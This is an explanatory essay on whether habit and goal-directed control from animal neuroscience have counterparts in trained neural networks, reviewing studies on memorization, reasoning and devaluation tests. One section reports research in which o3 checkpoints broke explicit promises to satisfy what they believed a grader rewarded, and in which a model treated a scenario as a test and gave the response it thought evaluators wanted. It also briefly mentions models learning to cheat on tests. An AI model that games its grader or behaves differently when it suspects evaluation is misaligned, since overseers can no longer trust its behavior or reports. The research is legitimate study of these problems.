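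The abstract claims a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the methods describe only one Qwen model, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work. The abstract also places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the later ones. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on different subsets of the data, only three layers consistently favored reasoning, and two of those were layers 1 and 2.

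The two kinds of prompt also differ in where the answer comes from. Naming the capital of France requires a fact stored in the weights, whereas the Paris prompt contains everything needed to answer it. Disabling the "recall" components might therefore impair access to stored knowledge, and disabling the "reasoning" components might impair use of information in the input. A fairer comparison would include questions that need several reasoning steps over stored facts and questions that need only one fact copied from the input.

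### Editing memorized text out of the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, changed a language model's weights to remove passages it had memorized, without identifying the passages first. Their method relies on curvature, which is roughly how quickly the model's error grows as its weights move in a given direction.

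A memorized passage depends on precise settings of the weights, so its error rises sharply when the weights change in certain directions, and these directions differ between passages. Suppose 1,000 examples all use one direction, and its curvature is 1 for each, so the average is also 1. A direction that matters only to one memorized passage might have a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others, which gives an average of 0.1. When curvature is averaged over many texts, the directions that the model uses for memorized passages therefore look flatter than those it uses for shared skills.

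To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million items of text through the model. For each weight matrix W, they found the main patterns in the activations entering it, v(j), and in the error signals returning to it, u(i). Each pattern has a strength, μ(j) or λ(i). They split the matrix into components, one for each pair of patterns:

C(i, j) = u(i)ᵀ W v(j)

curvature of component (i, j) = λ(i) × μ(j)

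C(i, j) measures how strongly the weights link the two patterns. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60 percent of the total means keeping only the first component.

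They applied the edit to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public, using the 60 percent threshold. The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model reproduced exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. On a second set, of famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. An earlier method, which uses examples of memorized text to learn what to remove, left 60 percent of the quotations intact and did similar damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

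Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the input | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could still plan a calculation but sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. On a question about the sheep in three towns, it followed the same steps as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorized such sums or used specialized directions in its weights to calculate them. Either way, arithmetic was closer to recitation than logic was, even though people think of arithmetic as reasoning.

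The rows for factual questions are more informative about where knowledge is stored. When the input contained the relevant text, the edited model did almost as well as the original, so the edit mainly damaged knowledge in the weights, not the ability to use information in the input. Rare facts also suffered more than common ones. Accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78 percent relative to the original model, while accuracy on a country's largest city barely changed. Bullinaria's damaged networks also kept common items longer than rare ones, so a separate store for facts is not needed to explain this part of the result.

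The result is a single dissociation, because removing flat directions harmed recitation and spared logic, but no corresponding edit harmed logic and spared recitation. Recitation could therefore depend more than logic on a system that both abilities use, as in the example of the damaged knee. The edited model's mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, but it answered computer science questions on the same benchmark as well as before, which is evidence against a purely general loss of capacity.

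An experiment on image recognition gives a closer parallel to the mice that regained sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs but gave 10 percent of the training images random, false labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing them. The trained network gave the false label for 81.6 percent of these images and the true one for 10.5 percent. After they removed part of the network, it gave the false label for 3.5 percent and the true one for 66.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67 to 71.7 percent. The removal uncovered an ability that the memorized answers had been masking, much as silencing the dorsolateral striatum did in the mice.

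### Memorized answers that depend on reasoning

If a network memorizes answers separately from working them out, damaging its reasoning should leave the memorized answers intact. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* with small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks, so that no earlier training could interfere.

In the first task, a four-layer network learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples. In the second, an eight-layer network learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, it had to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. The researchers gave 5 percent of the training questions in each task a false answer, which the network could not reach by reasoning and could only memorize. They then compared how each network handled these questions with how it handled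 new ones.

Both networks eventually gave nearly all the false answers they had been taught and also answered new questions almost perfectly. The addition network first learned to give the correct sums even for questions with false labels, and by step 4,000 it did so nearly 100 percent of the time. It began to give the false answers only after step 5,000. The finished network still contained information about the correct sums. At layer 2, the researchers could read the correct first digit from the activations for about 50 percent of the falsely labeled questions, and the false digit for about 10 percent. By layer 3, they could read the correct digit for about 0 percent and the false digit for about 100 percent.

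The network thus appeared to work out the right answer first and then replace it. To test whether the memorized answer depended on this earlier work, Du and colleagues used the questions about people. A network that had memorized a name such as "Helen" as the answer to a question would not need to identify Drew. The researchers removed the information that identified the person in the middle from the activations, one layer at a time. As controls, they removed a random direction in some tests and the average direction for the people in the middle in others.

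Removing this information made the memorized answers much less likely, especially at layer 2, but it harmed correct answers to new questions more. The components the network used for new questions also appeared to be mostly a subset of those it used for memorized ones. Du and colleagues conclude that memorization in these networks builds on reasoning instead of bypassing it.

Damaging individual attention heads in the addition network produced something close to a double dissociation. Disabling two heads that read the first digit of each number greatly impaired correct addition but affected memorized answers less. Disabling two heads that read the second digits impaired memorized answers about as much as disabling the first pair did, but impaired addition only mildly. A researcher who knew only these results might infer that the network has separate systems for adding and memorizing.

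The simpler explanation is that the heads attend to different digits, and the two abilities use those digits to different extents. The researchers measured the first digit of the answer, which depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, whereas a memorized answer can draw on any digit that helps to identify the question. Plaut's network had the same kind of specialization, and here the researchers could confirm it by looking at what each head attended to.

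The dependence was mostly one-way. Du and colleagues also took activations from an earlier stage of the addition network, before it had memorized any false answers, and substituted them in the late layers of the finished one. This sharply reduced memorization but barely affected addition. So in these networks, the later layers adjust the result of a shared calculation. On the sum 3536 + 4028, one neuron's activation fell from 2.07 at the earlier stage to 0.18 after the network had memorized the false answer 6108.

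This fits Merullo and colleagues' result that removing memorized text can leave reasoning largely intact. It is harder to reconcile with Fartale and colleagues' finding of separation in both directions, in which disabling reasoning components also barely affected recall. However, the studies define memory differently. In Du and colleagues' networks, each false answer competes with a correct one that the network can work out, while a model recalling the capital of France has no calculation to override. Their networks were also tiny compared with language models, which learn from a much wider range of text.

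### Whether recall and reasoning match habit and goal

Recall resembles habit because both use something stored earlier. Reasoning resembles goal-directed, or model-based, control because both combine several pieces of knowledge, as the network did to get from Adam to Helen. These similarities may not be enough to equate them.

Recall from a language model's weights does not match habit, because a goal-directed choice can also depend on knowledge stored there. A model told only that pellets now cause illness must still recall which lever delivers them. If a researcher disabled its recall components, the model might keep choosing that lever, as rats with damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum keep pressing for a devalued food. This would look like a habit, but the researcher would have removed knowledge that goal-directed action needs.

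Memorized false answers resemble habits more than recalled facts do. In both the image network and the addition network, a stored response overrode a better answer that the network could still produce, as an overtrained mouse keeps pressing a lever for a devalued pellet even though it knows what the lever brings. But the false answer was correct by the only standard used to train the network, and nothing later made it less valuable, whereas the pellet lost value after the mouse learned to press for it.

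None of the three studies varied the value of an outcome. Fartale and colleagues measured accuracy, Merullo and colleagues measured accuracy and recitation, and Du and colleagues compared memorized answers with correct ones, so every question had a fixed right answer by the study's own standard. Their methods could still help find a habit in a network if researchers first showed that the network kept choosing an outcome after it had lost its value, and then checked whether disabling a part stopped this behavior. Until someone does both, a "recall circuit" is evidence about where a network gets its answers, but not about whether those answers depend on their consequences.

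## Testing a trained network for habits

A rat learns that food pellets have lost their value by eating them and falling ill, or by eating them until it is full. A trained network doesn't eat, and it may never receive its training reward as an input. To test a network for habits, a researcher must therefore first find a way for devaluation to affect it.

### Why a frozen network looks habitual

Let the policy π(a | x, θ) be the probability that a network with weights θ chooses action a when it receives input x. The policy is frozen when the weights no longer change. Suppose a network has trained on the two levers until, in a particular chamber, it chooses L with probability 0.73 and R with probability 0.27. The experimenter then declares pellets worthless and tests the network in the same chamber with its weights frozen. The input and weights are unchanged, so the probabilities are too. Individual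 choices vary by chance, but the expected devaluation index is 0.5, the score of a perfect habit.

This would happen whatever the network computed. One network might multiply the chance of a pellet by a pellet's value, with both numbers stored in its weights, while another might store only a preference for L. Neither has received any information about the devaluation, so both score 0.5 and the test cannot distinguish them.

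A network that keeps its old behavior after the reward changes can easily be mistaken for a habitual one. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the weights, so once training ends, changing the reward changes nothing in the network. Its unchanged behavior is no more a habit than a rat's continued pressing would be if an experimenter poisoned the pellets in a storeroom and the rat had never tasted the poisoned ones. An agent whose memory lasts from one trial to the next may seem to be an exception, but the memory then counts as part of x, and the devaluation still has to enter x.

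### Three ways to devalue an outcome for a network

The simplest way to devalue a food is to add a statement to the input, such as "pellets now cause illness". The statement doesn't mention levers, so a network that switches to R must have combined it with something that links L to pellets. A network that stays with L may have a habit, or it may have failed to connect the statement with the lever. A researcher can check by asking the network which food L brings. To test whether any mention of illness makes the network avoid L, the researcher can state in other runs that a food neither lever brings now causes illness, a control borrowed from Adams and Dickinson's rat experiments.

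A language model may also discount the statement. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, chose not to put such information in the input, partly because a model would probably disbelieve an implausible claim. They also worried that a capable model would recognize the claim as part of a test and give the response it thought the evaluator wanted. They print a transcript in which OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treats a stated conflict between two parties' preferences as a test. They selected their transcripts as illustrations, so these do not show how often this happens.

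A second method is to change the reward in a separate training phase in which the network cannot press. Carvalho and colleagues describe a task with such a relearning phase between the original learning and the test. For the two-lever network, pellets would arrive without a press and give a reward of 0 while training continued to adjust the weights. If the network chose R in the test, it might have combined what it learned in the two phases.

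The network's pressing might also have changed by accident, because one set of weights handles everything. Suppose the network presses whenever a lever's score is above 0.8, and the score is the sum of 0.6 for the chamber and 0.4 for the lever. Receiving worthless pellets in that chamber might reduce the chamber's contribution to 0.2. The score would then fall from 1.0 to 0.6 and pressing would stop, even though the network had made no prediction about pellets. Testing with a second lever exposes this error, because the scores of L and R would fall together and the preference between them would stay the same.

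If the network keeps choosing L, the new training may have failed to remove the pellets' old value. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on one goal and then on another kept the values they had learned for features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not include those features. Such a network might still choose L to get pellets, because its estimate of their value is outdated. In a rat, experimenters would call this a failed devaluation, which they check for with a consumption test. The equivalent test for a network is to offer it pellets directly and see whether it still takes them.

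Højmark and colleagues came close to this second method with language models. They studied reward-seeking, in which a model's behavior depends on its representation of what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model further on different sets. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The documents described only these preferences, not how models behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

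The researchers then gave both copies tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They did this with two saved versions of a model from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, one from early in the run and one from late:

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
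|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to what the grader rewards, the opposite of what overtraining does to rats. But the o3 run covered many tasks, whereas an overtrained rat repeats one action. The documents also changed which action would earn the grader's approval, but not how much that approval was worth. Like contingency degradation in rats, this tests whether behavior follows the relation between action and outcome. A devaluation test would have to make the approval itself worthless.

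Insensitivity would have been ambiguous here too. In early experiments, models could answer direct questions about what the documents claimed but often did not use the information in their tasks. Højmark and colleagues changed the training to make the information easier to retrieve, but recall stayed low in some settings. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behavior did not prevent the wider misbehavior that can follow when a model learns to cheat. What a network learns in training may therefore have little influence on what it does.

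The third way is to give the network a changing need as part of its input. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) describes a model of the rat brain in which a lever activates a representation of the food it delivers. The value of that food depends on the animal's internal state, so the animal can be full of one food and still want another. A trained network could receive a similar signal, h, set to 1 to represent hunger for pellets and 0 to represent fullness.

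The hunger signal h has to vary during training. If the network scores action L as w × h + b and h is always 1 (hungry), training can only determine the sum of w and b. A network with w = 0.8 and b = 0 then fits the training as well as one with w = 0 and b = 0.8. When h is 0 (full), the first network scores L at 0 and looks goal-directed, while the second still scores it at 0.8 and looks habitual. This difference could be an accident of the starting weights.

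Varying hunger while training the network on the levers used in the test creates the opposite problem. The network could store a separate response for each combination of lever and hunger, and pass the test without predicting pellets. A better design would vary hunger while the network earns pellets in other ways, teach it L only while h is 1, and then test L with h at 0. To stop choosing L, the network would have to use something that L shares with the other ways of getting pellets. If it kept choosing L, it might have a habit, or, like Dickinson's less hungry rats, it might not yet have learned that hunger changes what pellets are worth.

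### A devaluation test on a trained network

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, ran a devaluation test on a deep network. Their agent resembles the one in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, whose habitual and goal-directed intentions share a policy network. In this version, the habitual intention depends on what the agent sees, and the goal is an image. The agent averages the two intentions, giving more weight to the more precise one:

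z = (w(h) × z(h) + w(g) × z(g)) / (w(h) + w(g)), where each w is 1 divided by the variance of that intention

In an example with invented numbers, an intention of −1 sends the agent left and +1 sends it right. Habit favors left, and the goal is now on the right. If the habitual intention has a variance of 1 and the goal-directed one a variance of 0.25, their weights (the inverse of each variance) are 1 and 4, the weighted average is 0.6, and the agent goes right. If practice reduces the habitual intention's variance to 0.0625, its weight rises to 16, the average becomes −0.6, and the agent goes left.

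The agent controlled a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze. At first the left exit gave the larger reward. For each of four training durations (40,000, 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 steps), the researchers trained 50 agents with different random starts. They then made the left exit worthless and replaced the goal image with a view of the right exit. In the first two trials, the agents with the two shorter durations clearly shifted to the right exit. The others shifted less, and their habitual intention carried more weight.

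This reproduces the effect of overtraining in a network that learned from camera images, but the result depends partly on the design. The habitual intention doesn't take the goal as an input, so replacing the goal image could not affect it in the first trial. The frozen-policy argument therefore applies to that half of the agent. Training determined how much influence that half had, but the researchers built the division into the agent. Learning also continued throughout the test, with rewards at the right exit, so only the first trials resemble the unrewarded test that rats take.

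In later trials, agents with longer training took longer to adapt, partly for a less expected reason than persistent habits. After the change, their habitual intention became less precise, so they relied more on the goal-directed one, which was also slow to adapt. A researcher who saw only the slow change in behavior could easily have attributed all of it to habit.

Other simulations of devaluation use hand-built models. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a rat that presses a lever and visits a food tray, and changes the food's reward from 1 to −1 after training. Such simulations test a theory of habit, but cannot show whether ordinary training would produce habits. Nobody seems to have published a devaluation test on a language model, or on any deep network that was not designed with a habitual and a goal-directed mode.

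### An experiment with identical copies

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a way to test a trained network for habits but have not run the test. They ask when an experiment on a machine can be evidence about a psychiatric disorder, using the example of compulsivity, which means repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences. In one experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for devalued outcomes and knew less about which response earned which outcome. Either excessive habit or weak goal-directed control could explain the repetition.

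In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards for its responses to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The researchers then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. They test the agent without feedback, so that it learns nothing during the test. If it still responds for the devalued outcome, three measurements should separate the two explanations:

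| Measurement | Excess habit predicts | Goal-directed deficit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Brief versus extended training | Insensitivity only after extended training | Similar insensitivity after both |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Intact | Impaired |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | Sensitivity returns | Sensitivity does not return |

In the two-lever example, if the network had excess habit, the briefly trained copy would go from choosing L 73 percent of the time to 5 percent, while the other copy would stay at 73 percent. Silencing the pathway would then bring the second copy down to about 5 percent too. If the network had a goal-directed deficit, both copies would stay near 73 percent, and silencing the pathway would not make either avoid L.

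Copying the network gives this design an advantage over animal experiments, because every rat has a different brain from the start. But the results may not match either column. On Dickinson's account, long training makes a rat press so steadily that it no longer notices that pressing matters. A network that lost its outcome knowledge in this way would become insensitive only after extended training, as excess habit predicts. Its knowledge would be impaired, though, and silencing would not restore its sensitivity, as the deficit predicts. Schulz and Scheuber's two explanations don't cover this case. They also leave out habits formed by repetition, which would produce the same results as excess habit.

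Researchers can make the silencing measurement only if they can tell the agent's habit components from its goal-directed ones. Schulz and Scheuber regard this measurement as the most informative, but concede that current networks rarely have such distinct components because their representations are entangled. If the same weights produced both the habit and the choice based on outcomes, silencing them would remove both. The agent would then fail to regain its sensitivity to devaluation, as expected from a goal-directed deficit, even if its insensitivity came from a habit. Researchers would need to check that silencing left the briefly trained copy sensitive to devaluation and left unrelated abilities intact.

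### What a language model may have read about habits

Language models pose another problem that rats do not, because the models' training text includes descriptions of habits. A model might keep responding after a long history of practice because psychology books report that behavior. Schulz and Scheuber warn that extrapolating from such text could reproduce the behavior predicted for excess habit.

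One proposed control is a "told copy", the same model without the training but with a description of its supposed training history in its input. If the told copy also keeps choosing the devalued outcome, the test cannot show that practice created a habit. If it does not, and it can use such descriptions on another task, then practice had an effect that the description did not.

They also recommend asking language models from other developers to predict the results in advance. If these models predict the change, the experiment cannot distinguish a real change in the agent from a continuation of familiar text. They tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after stories of trauma and fell after relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes.

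Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced similar states in them. They found that none of the studies on machines trained on text had ruled out extrapolation, though language models did the coding and no human coder has checked it. Silencing avoids this problem because the input stays the same, so the text can't explain a change in the response. Using a network that never trained on language, such as Han and colleagues' agent, also avoids it.

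Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave tasks that psychologists use on people to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. One was a two-step choice task like the one Gillan and colleagues used, where a choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. GPT-3's choices showed the pattern expected of model-based learning, but behavior alone leaves much unknown about how the network made them.

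That pattern can be written as a short rule, which is to repeat the last choice if it led to its usual place and was rewarded, or if it led to the other place and was not rewarded, and to switch otherwise. A network could follow this rule from the text of recent trials without predicting where a choice leads or what the payoff is worth. If the coins became worthless, a network following the rule would keep making the same choices, whereas a planner would stop paying for the coins. Gillan and colleagues found a link in people between such choices and sensitivity to devaluation, but it may not hold in a network that produces the choices differently.

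Binz and Schulz were cautious about familiar tests because GPT-3 could have encountered them in training. It gave correct or human-like answers to all 12 short written problems in their first set, but many of these came from famous experiments, and small changes to the problems often led to strange answers. In a well-known logic puzzle about four cards, GPT-3 chose the correct two, but it chose a wrong pair when the researchers listed the cards in a different order. The two-step task was harder to answer from memory because a program generated its trials, but published papers report its standard results.

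### What the two terms could name inside a network

The most cautious view is that "habit" and "goal-directed" only describe a network's behavioral profile. This view is compatible with different mechanisms producing similar behavior. Fang and Rajan's transformer, for example, found rewards much as a planner would, but without standard planning. Measuring behavior can also be useful in itself. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A model can have an ability and not apply it to its goal. In the paper's tests, most models were reasonably good at estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements when this was their only task, but much worse when it was part of a larger one.

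The same example shows the weakness of relying on profiles. A model could score well on this measure by running a practiced routine, even if it would keep pursuing a worthless outcome, so two tests of "goal-directedness" may disagree. Even within devaluation tests, a network that switches to R when its input includes the statement that pellets cause illness might not switch when it is taught this in a separate training phase. A profile summarizes past tests and gives little reason to expect any particular result from the next one.

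A single internal cause that explained many results would refute this view. For example, researchers might find a component whose removal restores sensitivity after a stated devaluation, after devaluation by separate training, and after contingency degradation. The term "habit" would then refer to something inside that network. The result would have to recur in networks trained from different random starting weights, and removing the component would have to leave their other abilities intact.

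The terms may also name two algorithms, which may share the same weights. One would retrieve a response to the current situation, and the other would combine predicted outcomes with their present value. Han and colleagues built an agent in which a single policy network carries out both. They designed the two modes themselves, but Russin and colleagues' transformers developed two kinds of learning with different properties in one network, and Gibson and colleagues' small transformers developed two mechanisms for in-context learning.

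None of the networks that developed two methods through training was tested with a change in the value of an outcome, which is the weak point of this evidence. Training may also produce methods that fit neither description, as it seems to have done in Fang and Rajan's network. A theorist who assumes a mixture of two algorithms could reproduce any devaluation index between 0.06 and 0.5 in the two-lever example by adjusting the share of each, so an index alone could never count against the idea of a mixture.

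A stricter test would be to change what a network stores about its actions. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that language models stored relationships mainly as links between pairs of items and combined the links later. A network would need to do the same to connect a lever to a pellet and the pellet to its value. The stored relationships depended on a small set of keys and values spread across the network, and changing these implanted "false memories" that predictably altered the models' behavior.

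In the two-lever network, a researcher could try to edit the link between L and pellets so that it points to sucrose. After the pellets lose their value, this edit should make the briefly trained copy return to L, because that copy uses the link to choose. If the overtrained copy uses a stored response, the edit should not change its choice. The researcher could also edit the link before devaluation, when both copies prefer L, so that it points to a food the network dislikes. If both copies then avoided L equally, both would be using what L brings, and the difference in their sensitivity to devaluation could not come from one of them not using outcomes. This would refute the two-algorithm explanation for that pair of networks.

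The strongest claim is that "habit" and "goal-directed" name separable parts. The best evidence comes from brains, above all from the overtrained mice that regained sensitivity when researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum. The nearest result in a trained network comes from Merullo and colleagues, whose image network gave more correct answers after they removed directions in its weights that supported memorized answers. Qin and colleagues found that researchers can also target particular relationships in a language model, but they changed stored knowledge, which is only one ingredient of goal-directed choice.

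The evidence for separable parts is much weaker in networks than in brains. Du and colleagues found that memorized answers depended on the same components as reasoning, and damage to a single pathway in Plaut's reading network produced opposite deficits. No one has yet looked for a habit component in a network after first showing, with a fair devaluation test, that long training made it insensitive to devaluation but left its knowledge of outcomes intact.

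In such a network, researchers could look for the smallest set of components whose removal stops it from choosing the devalued lever, then remove the same set from a briefly trained copy. If that copy still switched levers after devaluation, the habit would depend on parts that outcome-based choice does not need. If it could no longer switch, and this happened in many independently trained networks, the claim that habit and outcome-based choice rely on separable parts would fail for networks of that kind. Failing to find a suitable set in one network would be much weaker evidence against the claim, because the search might have missed it.
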